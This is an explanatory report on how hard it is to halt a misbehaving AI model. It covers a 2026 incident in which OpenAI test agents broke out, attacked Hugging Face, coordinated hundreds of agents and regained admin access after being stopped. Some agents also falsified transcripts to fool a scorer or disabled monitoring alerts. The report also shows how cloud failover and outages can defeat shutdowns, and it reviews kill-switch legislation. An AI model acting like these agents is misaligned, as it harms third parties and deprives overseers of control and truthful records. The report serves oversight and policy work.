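The companies connected their cases on 20 July, after a public announcement and a conversation between them had failed to reveal the link. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. OpenAI realised from this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that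 OpenAI gave at a security conference.

### From stopping the runs to stopping the model

Much of what the agents had built remained after their runs were ended. In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six programs the agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas they used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting and cut most of the research environment's outside connections.

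Halting the agents required this cleanup as well as stopping the model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, one group of agents using a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

Stopping individual agents would have done even less. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor, which gave out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this successor, directly or through other agents. If a responder had ended the busiest run, other agents could still have read the instructions it left behind.

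By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work on the main research model's family and locked its weights. But OpenAI writes that it stopped all training and use of the model, and of other models derived from it, on 25 July, so the earlier report was either premature or covered less than it seemed to. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training), which had been handling a small amount of traffic.

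OpenAI moved the affected weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. These steps went much further than the revocation of Fable 5. The response also shows how hard it is to confirm that a model has stopped. OpenAI owned every copy and had staff across the company working on the problem, but still took ten days from the first stop to find the last known running version. A developer with copies at four cloud providers would need four such searches, three or four of them by other companies' staff.

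GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, played a smaller part and is not on OpenAI's list of shutdowns. The company reported no effect on the availability of its products. It argues that the model behaves differently with its normal safeguards. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, the model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in that result. If it holds up, a developer may sometimes be able to keep a model available by restricting the conditions in which it runs, even when the fault comes partly from the weights.

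The table shows how long each stage lasted and which of the four conditions for a halt was missing.

| Stage (UTC) | Length | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| First alert, 27 June, to the shutdown of the internal service, 5 July | 8 days | Willingness at OpenAI, or an understanding of the danger |
| Evaluations restart, 7 July, to the first confirmed leak at Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | About 4 days | Knowledge, at both OpenAI and Modal |
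| First confirmed leak to the last recorded action, 13 July, 14:14 | 2 days, 9 hours, 36 minutes | Knowledge at Hugging Face, until it connected its alerts |
| Last recorded action to OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 5 days, 21 hours, 49 minutes | Knowledge at OpenAI; technical access to the model at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's alert to the first stop, 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours, 34 minutes | Probably knowledge of the cause; OpenAI has not explained the delay |
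| First stop to the reported shutdown of the model family, 23 July | About 4 days | A complete view of what was running |
| Reported shutdown to the discovery of the last checkpoint, 29 July | About 6 days | Knowledge that the checkpoint was still running |

Hugging Face could defend its own systems and OpenAI could end its own test without a contract or a court order, so the legal right to act does not appear in the last column. In a case with a separate host, establishing that right could easily have added to the delay.

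Responders began stopping runs 8 days, 12 hours and 59 minutes after the first confirmed leak. The full halt took about 12 days if one accepts the report of 23 July and 18 days if one counts the last checkpoint. Hugging Face's own halt took less than two and a half days. A victim that can protect itself should not wait for the developer, but Hugging Face's success also removed the clearest sign that the agents were still out of control.

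### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

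Wijk and colleagues found evidence of the attack in plain text, and they describe agents that recognised it as outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI had software for reading its models' reasoning, but used it mainly on agents that write code for its staff rather than on research runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

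That is plausible but incomplete. The tool that raised the alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, also worked, but the people who read the alert let the run continue. To address this weakness, OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause an activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

The investigators also found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, wrongly believing that an automated scorer would read them to check for cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its scorers or monitors finally see. The two statements may refer to different records. In either case, a company deciding whether to halt an agent should compare the agent's transcript with records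 the agent cannot edit, such as a host's network records.

The investigation left the halt largely unexamined. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside its scope. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. Their evidence about what the attacking agents did is much stronger than the available evidence about why OpenAI took so long to stop them, and OpenAI is the only source for the 5 hours and 34 minutes.

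### California's lawsuit

In August, Schneier, a security specialist, asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI for the attack under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 after its author released it as an experiment. Prosecution would be difficult because the Act applies mainly to people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to do that.

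California brought a civil case that does not require proof of such intent. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

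The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. To halt its agents sooner, OpenAI would need better monitoring if it missed the signs, but different people or incentives if it ignored them. The advice of 27 June fits either case, since the staff saw the activity but may not have understood it. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

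The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert came on 19 July, a day before its exchange with Hugging Face. The state's version fairly describes how OpenAI learned about the break-in at Hugging Face, but it leaves out that OpenAI had already begun stopping the runs for another reason.

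Other allegations suggest this was not an isolated failure. OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's own early October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports and its stronger safeguards.

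No court has ruled on any of this. California wants orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalty is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. The case could be more valuable for the evidence it produces. The state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which may reveal what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and whether anyone more senior agreed to let the run continue.

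## What cloud outages show about stopping and restarting systems

OpenAI has not explained why its responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the company's own agents, and no host has published a detailed record of halting a misbehaving model. But cloud companies publish detailed accounts of their outages, called postmortems. These describe failures in the same control planes, account suspensions and traffic routing that someone would use to halt a model.

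These were ordinary outages, so anything we conclude from them about halting a misbehaving model is an inference. The engineers were trying to restore the service, and no agent was working against them. The companies also wrote most of the accounts themselves. Their postmortems are good evidence of how a control can break, but they can't show how often a halt would fail.

### When the machines run but the controls don't

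On the night of 19 October 2025, two automated programs at AWS clashed while updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, and left the address blank. Many other AWS services in Northern Virginia relied on DynamoDB, including the system that manages rented servers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

Servers already running stayed healthy all night. But AWS's management system needs a current "lease" on a physical server before it can change the state of the virtual machines there, such as by shutting one down. It could not renew leases without DynamoDB, so they gradually expired over the next two and a half hours. AWS does not report how many shutdown commands failed. Some customers could not sign in to the control panel for about an hour and a half, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. Someone trying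 to halt a model that night might have been unable to shut down its virtual machines or to ask AWS to do it through the usual support channel.

If a developer rents its machines and its engineers can still log in to a server directly, they can end the program that serves the model without shutting down the machine. On Bedrock, the developer would have to reach someone at AWS by another route.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had a similar effect. A system called Service Control checks that each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Someone added a policy record with blank fields, which Google's databases copied around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere. Google's incident report, copied in full in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), lists the services for managing access and encryption keys among those affected.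 Customers had intermittent trouble reaching these controls, but the servers they already rented kept running. A developer could therefore have struggled to disable the encryption key for its model's weights while the model kept answering requests.

Google promised to change Service Control so that requests still go through when one of its checks fails. Engineers call this failing open, and it makes sense for most online services. Failing open could be dangerous if the check enforces a halt. Suppose the freight company's account is blocked because its agent broke into a port. If the check that blocks the account later crashes and fails open, the agent could regain access. A check that enforces a halt should fail closed, even though a fault might then sometimes shut out an innocent customer.

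The command to stop a machine can also fail by itself. In May 2025, Google had trouble terminating Spot VMs worldwide. These are cheap virtual machines that Google can take back when it needs the capacity. The incident lasted almost nine hours, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025).

### How long a stop order takes to spread

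Google had prepared a "red button" to turn off the part of Service Control that crashed. Its engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had the button ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began and finished the rollout at 40 minutes. The fix took about 15 minutes to reach every region, whereas the faulty record had done so in seconds.

The responders acted fast and had a purpose-built switch, but half an hour still passed between finding the cause and finishing the rollout. A company that promises to halt a model "immediately" should say whether it means the moment someone triggers the shutdown or the moment the last copy stops.

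A faster switch has its own risks. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare staff followed their standard procedure and turned off an internal testing tool with a kill switch built to disable faulty traffic rules. The order reached the whole network within about a minute. But the switch had never been used on that type of rule, and using it triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for roughly 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025). Similarly, a kill switch that a host has tested on a small model may not work safely on a service spread across thousands of chips.

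Cloudflare has since begun rolling out most configuration updates in stages, with automatic checks that reverse a bad one. This would probably have prevented the December outage. The same process could also slow down a halt sent through it, or even reverse the halt, because a successful halt causes a sudden rise in failed requests, which is also a sign of a bad update. An emergency stop may therefore need its own fast route that engineers have already tested on the systems it is meant to stop.

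Stored addresses can cause further delay. Computers often store a service's address so that they don't have to look it up each time. When OpenAI's address system failed in December 2024, stored addresses kept its services working for up to 20 minutes. If a serving operator tries to halt a model by removing its address, programs that have stored the old one may still reach it, so the operator also has to make the model's servers refuse requests.

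Meta found a different problem when it tested how its data centres would cope with a sudden loss of power. Its orchestrator, Twine, sends programs a signal to shut down. Meta (2026) reports that the signal also shut down the parts of Twine that were sending it, so some programs never received it. Engineers fixed this by letting the control services ignore shutdown signals related to power. The tests eventually included switching off large regions that ran AI workloads, so they were closer to a deliberate mass shutdown than any of the accidental outages. Whoever halts a model across a data centre should stop the control system last, after checking that every copy has received the signal.

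### Responders who cannot reach their own controls

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, or groups of servers, which it manages with software called Kubernetes. On 11 December 2024, it installed a new monitoring service that sent so many requests to the Kubernetes control planes that they stopped working in most of the large clusters. Engineers knew the cause three minutes after the first alert. They only had to remove the new service, but that required the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept the command.

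The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). Engineers had known how to fix the problem almost from the start, but regaining access took time. To do so, they made the clusters smaller, blocked other traffic to the administrative controls and added more computers to handle the commands.

OpenAI's agents overloaded and crashed an internal service in July 2026, so a misbehaving model could plausibly cause this kind of lockout by accident. The people responding would then know what to stop and have the right to stop it, but lack the technical access to do so. An emergency login is of little use if it depends on the same overloaded control plane. The company needs to reserve some capacity for administrators' commands and prevent ordinary programs from using it.

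During routine maintenance in October 2021, a command meant to assess the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centres disconnected the network instead. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*. *What can the data center industry learn from the Facebook blackout?* (Dunn, 2021) reports that Facebook also lost access to its internal systems and that the outage lasted about six hours.

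A company that has lost all remote access to its machines may have to send someone to the data centre. Facebook could send its own staff to its own data centres. A developer on rented machines would probably need the host's permission to enter, and its engineers might not know which building to go to. The developer should keep the host's emergency phone number where its staff can find it without using the host's cloud.

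During the June 2025 outage, Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed too, so they had no warning and could not tell how badly the outage was affecting them. If a developer's monitoring runs on the same cloud as its model, a failure there could hide misbehaviour while the developer is unable to stop it.

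Cloudflare had protected its internal systems with its own security products, so an outage of those products could lock out the people trying to repair them. Only a few staff could use the emergency access routes. By spring 2026, it had built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services and tested them in an exercise with more than 200 staff.

### What a suspension or deletion takes with it

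Of these outages, the one most like a host halting a developer was a mistake. Railway runs other people's software on its own machines and on machines it rents from AWS and Google. On 19 May 2026, an automated process at Google wrongly suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. Google's machines stopped running Railway's software, and Railway lost access to its disks. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) gives conflicting start times, but the suspension clearly took effect within minutes at most.

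The Railway outage is good evidence that a cloud provider can quickly stop everything a large customer runs on its machines. It also shows that doing so may cut off access to programs hosted elsewhere. Railway kept the list of routes to all its programs on Google's machines. Once stored copies of the list expired, visitors could no longer reach programs on Railway's own servers or at AWS, although those programs were still running.

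If one of those programs had been an agent, the suspension might have cut off its users without stopping it. The postmortem describes failures of incoming traffic, but an agent that opens its own connections to a port's website may not need incoming traffic to keep working. Its owner could find that the dashboard wouldn't load and wrongly assume that the agent had stopped too.

Google restored Railway's access to its account within ten minutes of Railway finding the cause. Railway then had to recover the disks, servers and network separately, which took most of the night. Meanwhile, its customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because the control panel and API were offline, according to InfoQ (2026). Investigators could lose access to an agent's records in the same way, even if the host deletes nothing.

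Deleting a system is worse than stopping it. In early 2023, Google staff set up a private cloud, a separate group of machines and storage, for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. They left one field blank, so Google's system gave the private cloud a one-year term. In May 2024, after the term ended, the system automatically deleted the private cloud without warning UniSuper. The outage lasted about a week, according to Data Center Dynamics.

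According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google deleted only one of UniSuper's private clouds, not the fund's whole account as early reports suggested, and backups in a separate Google storage service survived. UniSuper had first said that those backups were gone too and that it had to rely on copies held by another company, TechSpot reports. Google's version is probably more accurate because it followed an internal review, though Google also had a reputation to protect. In both versions, UniSuper recovered because it had copies outside the part that Google deleted.

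A host that deletes an account to halt an agent could destroy the logs of what the agent did. If the account belongs to a developer, the host could also delete the weights that investigators need to reproduce the fault. The host can halt the agent without losing either by blocking access and stopping the machines. If somebody has to delete the weights, perhaps to prevent theft, investigators should first copy the logs to an account that the deletion won't affect.

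### The same model on different chips

A host also needs to know whether a fault affects only its own copies of a model. Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own service, using Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate faults in the systems that ran the model, not to changes in the model itself.

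One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On Bedrock, the share peaked at 0.18 per cent, and on Vertex AI it was below 0.0004 per cent. Someone testing the model only on Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed it. The effect could also vary widely between users, because anyone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

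The other two faults affected TPU servers on Anthropic's own service but neither of the outside clouds. One made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. It appeared only with certain settings and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

Each fault needed its own repair. Anthropic began rolling out a fix for the routing fault on 4 September and finished on its own service and Vertex AI by 16 September. Bedrock followed on 18 September, according to FAUN.dev (2025), so its customers could still encounter the fault two weeks after Anthropic began fixing it.

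These faults made Claude's answers worse, but there is no evidence that they made it dangerous. They do make it harder to tell whether a problem comes from the weights. Two unconnected customers who report the same strange behaviour may be using the same faulty servers, so a matching report from a second host with different chips is much better evidence of a fault in the weights. A clean test on one host also doesn't show that the model is safe on another.

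Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations, which made the faults harder to reproduce. A developer would have the same difficulty with a dangerous fault.

### How failover can undo a halt

Failover automatically moves work from machines that stop responding to other machines. It protects customers from power cuts and broken equipment. But software that detects only missing replies can't distinguish a server that has broken down from one that somebody has stopped on purpose.

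On 20 October 2026, a damaged underground cable cut the power to a Google data centre near London. The backup generators did not start because their controller measured voltage on a line that staff had disconnected for repairs, and so registered the building as still having power. The batteries ran out, and the servers went down at 7 am. Google Cloud (2026) reports that Dataflow, a service for processing data, began sending new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute. Other services also moved their work, which overloaded two neighbouring zones (separate groups of machines in the same region).

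For several hours, customers had trouble creating, changing or deleting some resources across the region. Dataflow jobs in the building that had lost power didn't respond to cancellation requests until it was restored. The jobs then recovered without losing data.

Dataflow mostly behaved as its customers would want, but the same behaviour would be a problem for someone who had cut the power to stop an agent. New work would already have moved to another building, and the interrupted work could resume where it left off as soon as the power returned, unless someone had found a way to cancel it first. The faulty generator controller is another reason to confirm a halt with test requests, since a control panel may be measuring the wrong thing.

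The same thing can happen between clouds if a developer or customer has accounts with more than one. Suppose three hosts, A, B and C, each run the same model. Each answers 3,000 requests a second and can handle 4,000. The developer's routing software tests each host every ten seconds and stops sending requests to a host after three failed tests. Host A discovers that the model has been breaking into ports and shuts down all the copies it runs.

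About 30 seconds later, the router sends A's customers to B and C. Together, those hosts now receive 9,000 requests a second and can answer 8,000. Host A has stopped all its copies of the model, which handled a third of the traffic, but the model answers only a ninth fewer requests than before.

| Action | Answers a second at A | At B | At C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
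| A stops; failover stays on | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| A stops; the developer has turned off failover for this model | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| All three hosts revoke the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The freight company's agent was using host A. Its program sends the whole conversation with every request, so host B receives the email with the password and the list of bookings that the agent has already cancelled. The copy at B can continue with the next booking, so the halt has delayed the agent by perhaps half a minute.

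Programs will resend many of the 1,000 requests a second that B and C can't answer, which adds to the load and could bring down a host that was working normally. That would stop more of the model, but by accident, and other services on the same machines may also fail.

To prevent this, the developer should set its router to refuse requests for the faulty version before any host shuts down its copies. Host A can't do this alone if the developer controls the router. A customer may also use its own software to switch between clouds, without A or the developer knowing. In that case, the only reliable solution is for B and C to refuse the model too. The error message can also help. Many programs respond to "server unavailable" by trying elsewhere, but a message that the operator has withdrawn the model can make the customer's software stop if its programmers wrote it to do so.

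If the fault comes from A's chips and the copies at B and C are healthy, failover should stay on, because moving customers to B and C fixes the problem. The hosts need to find out whether the fault is limited to A, and until they do, it is safer to assume that a dangerous fault may be in every copy.

Engineers can disable failover in an emergency. During the October 2025 outage, an AWS system kept removing healthy equipment from service because its tests gave false alarms. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 am but didn't turn off the automatic failover until 9:36 am, even though nobody had built the system to resist being turned off.

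Companies have good commercial reasons to add more failover. After Google's mistaken suspension, Railway announced that it would spread its databases across AWS and its own machines, and immediately restart lost work if one cloud became unavailable. This will benefit its customers, but if Google ever had a good reason to suspend Railway, the suspension would stop much less than the one in May did.

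### Why a restart can take longer than the halt

Restoring a large system usually took much longer than diagnosing the fault. Times in the table run from the first alert for OpenAI and Railway, and from the start of the fault for the others.

| Outage | Cause known | First repair or restored access | Main recovery complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | 3 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes | 4 hours 25 minutes |
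| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes, with some products later |
| AWS, October 2025 | 50 minutes | 1 hour 27 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Railway, May 2026 | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | About 8 hours |

When DynamoDB came back at AWS, the management system tried to renew its leases on a huge number of servers at once. The work took so long that leases expired before it finished, which created more work. AWS had no procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited new requests and restarted parts of the system to clear the queue, but then had to deal with a backlog of network changes.

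Google's largest regions had a similar problem in June 2025, when copies of Service Control all restarted together and overloaded the database they needed. Programmers can reduce this risk by making each copy wait a random time before it tries again, and wait longer after each failure, but Google had not done this for Service Control. At OpenAI, services overloaded some clusters again by all trying to download what they needed at once.

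A large AI service could be especially prone to overload when it restarts, because every server has to load the model's weights before it can answer anything. Customers' programs may also have been retrying throughout the halt. If a developer turns on every copy at once, the first ones to start could receive all the unanswered requests from around the world.

Systems can also depend on each other in a circle, so that none can start until another is running. Meta tests for such circles before it installs new software and keeps a separate recovery kit to start Twine when Twine's own services are down. A developer might discover such a circle if, for example, its key server runs on the machines that need the key to start.

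The safer approach is to bring back a few servers, check them and add more gradually. After the London power cut, Google's engineers kept customers out until they had checked the storage, and most virtual machines were working about six hours after the servers went down. Bringing a halted model back gradually also lets whoever approved the restart check whether it still misbehaves before it reaches everyone.

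Whoever restarts a model should also check which version has started. During the recovery from the London outage, some machines running Apigee Edge, a Google service that manages connections between programs, couldn't reach the site that held their updates, so they started with older software. If a developer has halted a model to replace faulty weights or add a new filter, the same failure could bring back the version that caused the harm.

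## Laws and proposals on who must be able to halt a model

Cloud companies build kill switches and practise restarts because outages cost them money. No American law requires the developer of a powerful AI model to keep a working way to halt it, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. The bill would create that requirement. The European Union and California already regulate frontier models, but their rules put the duties on developers and do not require a host to stop another company's model.

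### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The wording discussed here comes from a draft dated ten days earlier, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds, deadlines and penalties for the introduced version.

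The bill applies to an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others through an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered entity would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system.

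The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, would write detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The Secretary would have to consider graduated measures, from throttling to a full shutdown, and the risk that a halt could disrupt critical infrastructure. One of these measures is moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which could keep a hospital's software working but could also allow a misbehaving agent to continue.

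A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could order a halt only after such an incident. Four kinds of events would qualify, but only if they happened outside structured testing such as red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment).

| Event | Minimum harm | Would the freight company's agent count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interference with it | None | No, because nobody tried to stop it |
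| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | Ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Almost certainly not |
| The model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | Not on the known facts |
| Loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | None | Arguable |

The freight company wanted space for forty containers, and its agent pursued that goal by cancelling other firms' bookings. A lawyer for the company serving the model could therefore deny that anyone had lost control. CISA could reply that nobody intended the cancellations, and that the draft specifically mentions models disobeying instructions around critical infrastructure, which includes ports. Because the definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm, it might also cover a coding agent that deletes the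 wrong folder. Unless the rules narrow the definition, companies will either send CISA many trivial reports or decide for themselves which incidents matter.

The draft bill's emergency power requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". If harm is likely but has not yet happened, the government can warn the company but cannot order it to stop. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe, but the bill uses a similar phrase in its guidance on graduated measures rather than in the emergency power.

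The draft bill is a poor fit for both the June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the July attack on Hugging Face, although Lieu's office wrote that it addresses the problems behind both. In June, officials feared that hackers would misuse Fable 5, but misuse would count, if at all, only after it had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The July attack began inside a test and, Broadband Breakfast notes, involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the test exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the controlled environment. It could also argue that OpenAI qualifies through the models it sells and therefore has duties for every system of that size it runs. Both arguments are reasonable, but either could fail.

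An order would take effect even while the company was challenging it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

Under the draft, anyone who receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how it has been running). They would also have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that they have complied. CISA would then verify the halt through an audit, an inspection or technical records. Preserving the weights keeps evidence that investigators need, but it leaves a copy that someone could restart or steal, so whoever holds the weights should lock them. The draft sets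 no maximum time to halt, and CISA's standards on how to shut a model down would be voluntary.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. Even the higher penalty may not deter the largest developers, since Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX alone will cost it about $100 million a day at full delivery. The Attorney General could also take a developer to court, where defying a judge's order would be much riskier than paying a daily penalty.

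A clause on compliance could weaken the whole bill. Under it, a violation caused by a "technical defect" does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Taken literally, this would excuse a company whose kill switch failed in a real emergency, as long as the company repaired the switch within that time. The exception makes sense for a late form or a fault found in a drill, and Congress could easily limit it to those cases.

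### Whether the bill covers a cloud provider

Whether the draft bill covers a company does not depend on who trained the model, although Lieu's office describes the bill as a duty on developers. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock and offers it to customers through a hosted service, so it meets the first two tests. It would be a covered entity if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from Claude in the previous year. AWS would then have to report incidents, obey the Secretary's orders and be able to halt the model, as Anthropic would for its own service.

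The draft's revenue test is unclear on two points. First, "such technology" could mean a single model version or a whole family. If each version counts separately, a company might run its newest and most capable model for months before any duty applied to it. Fable 5, for example, earned no revenue in 2025 because Anthropic released it in June 2026. Second, the draft doesn't specify whether AWS should count everything customers pay for Claude or only the share it keeps, although "gross revenue" suggests the full amount. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and could settle both points.

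The draft also includes operators of systems that incorporate the technology, so it could cover a company that sells a product built on someone else's model. GitHub's Copilot, for example, offered Fable 5. If the revenue were large enough, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, would have to be able to withdraw the model from Copilot, though it could not shut down the copies that Anthropic runs.

The bill would probably not cover CoreWeave when it rents bare servers to OpenAI, because CoreWeave operates the machines but OpenAI installs and runs the model and offers it to the public. The same is true of SpaceX when it rents Colossus to Anthropic, although the bill might cover SpaceX as the operator of its own model, Grok. A company that only leases out a building would be even less likely to be covered.

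These hosts can stop a model by shutting down its machines, but the Secretary could not order them to do it. An order addressed to OpenAI would not clearly give CoreWeave the right to suspend service under their contract. OpenAI could comply by asking CoreWeave to stop the servers, but if it refused, the government would probably need a court order that named CoreWeave. Congress could avoid the delay of seeking one by letting the Secretary address orders to hosts as well.

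### An order to stop a copy that the developer cannot reach

The draft requires a company to be able to shut down a covered technology "of such covered entity", a phrase with at least two plausible meanings. The ambiguity would matter if the Secretary ordered Anthropic to shut down a Claude version that also runs on Bedrock, where only AWS can stop it.

On a narrow reading, each company is responsible for the copies it operates. Anthropic would stop its own service and notify AWS, and the Secretary would send AWS a separate order. This matches how control is divided, but the government would need to know every company running the model. Any company it overlooked would receive a notice from Anthropic but no order to stop. An operator below the revenue threshold could lawfully ignore the notice unless its contract with the developer required it to act.

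On a broad reading of the draft, Claude remains Anthropic's technology wherever it runs, and Anthropic must be able to stop every copy. Anthropic would then need contracts that oblige each cloud provider to withdraw a model on request, or the technical means to do so itself. Without either, it might face penalties for a copy it could not stop. The draft makes no exception when compliance is impossible, although the Secretary must consider good-faith efforts when setting a penalty.

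The broad reading would cause particular trouble in isolated deployments. If Anthropic built a way to halt Claude Gov on Homeland Security's order, it would create the remote shutdown that the Department of War had feared. The narrow reading avoids this conflict, but the Department of War would not be a covered entity because it doesn't sell the model. The government would have to act outside the bill to order the Department to stop.

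Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change the models once they have the files. However, the draft does not expressly exempt open-weight models. A cloud provider that earned $500 million from hosting an expensive open-weight model would seem to meet every test, and it could stop its own copies.

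Under either reading, a developer will need a current list of the companies that run its weights, and a clause in each contract requiring the company to stop running them when the developer passes on a lawful order. The developer should not wait for Congress to choose between the readings before arranging both.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if they won both houses, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes AI as one of the few subjects on which the parties still cooperate.

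### The European Union, California and New York

The EU's AI Act contains the strongest power now in force to order a halt. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. If a provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

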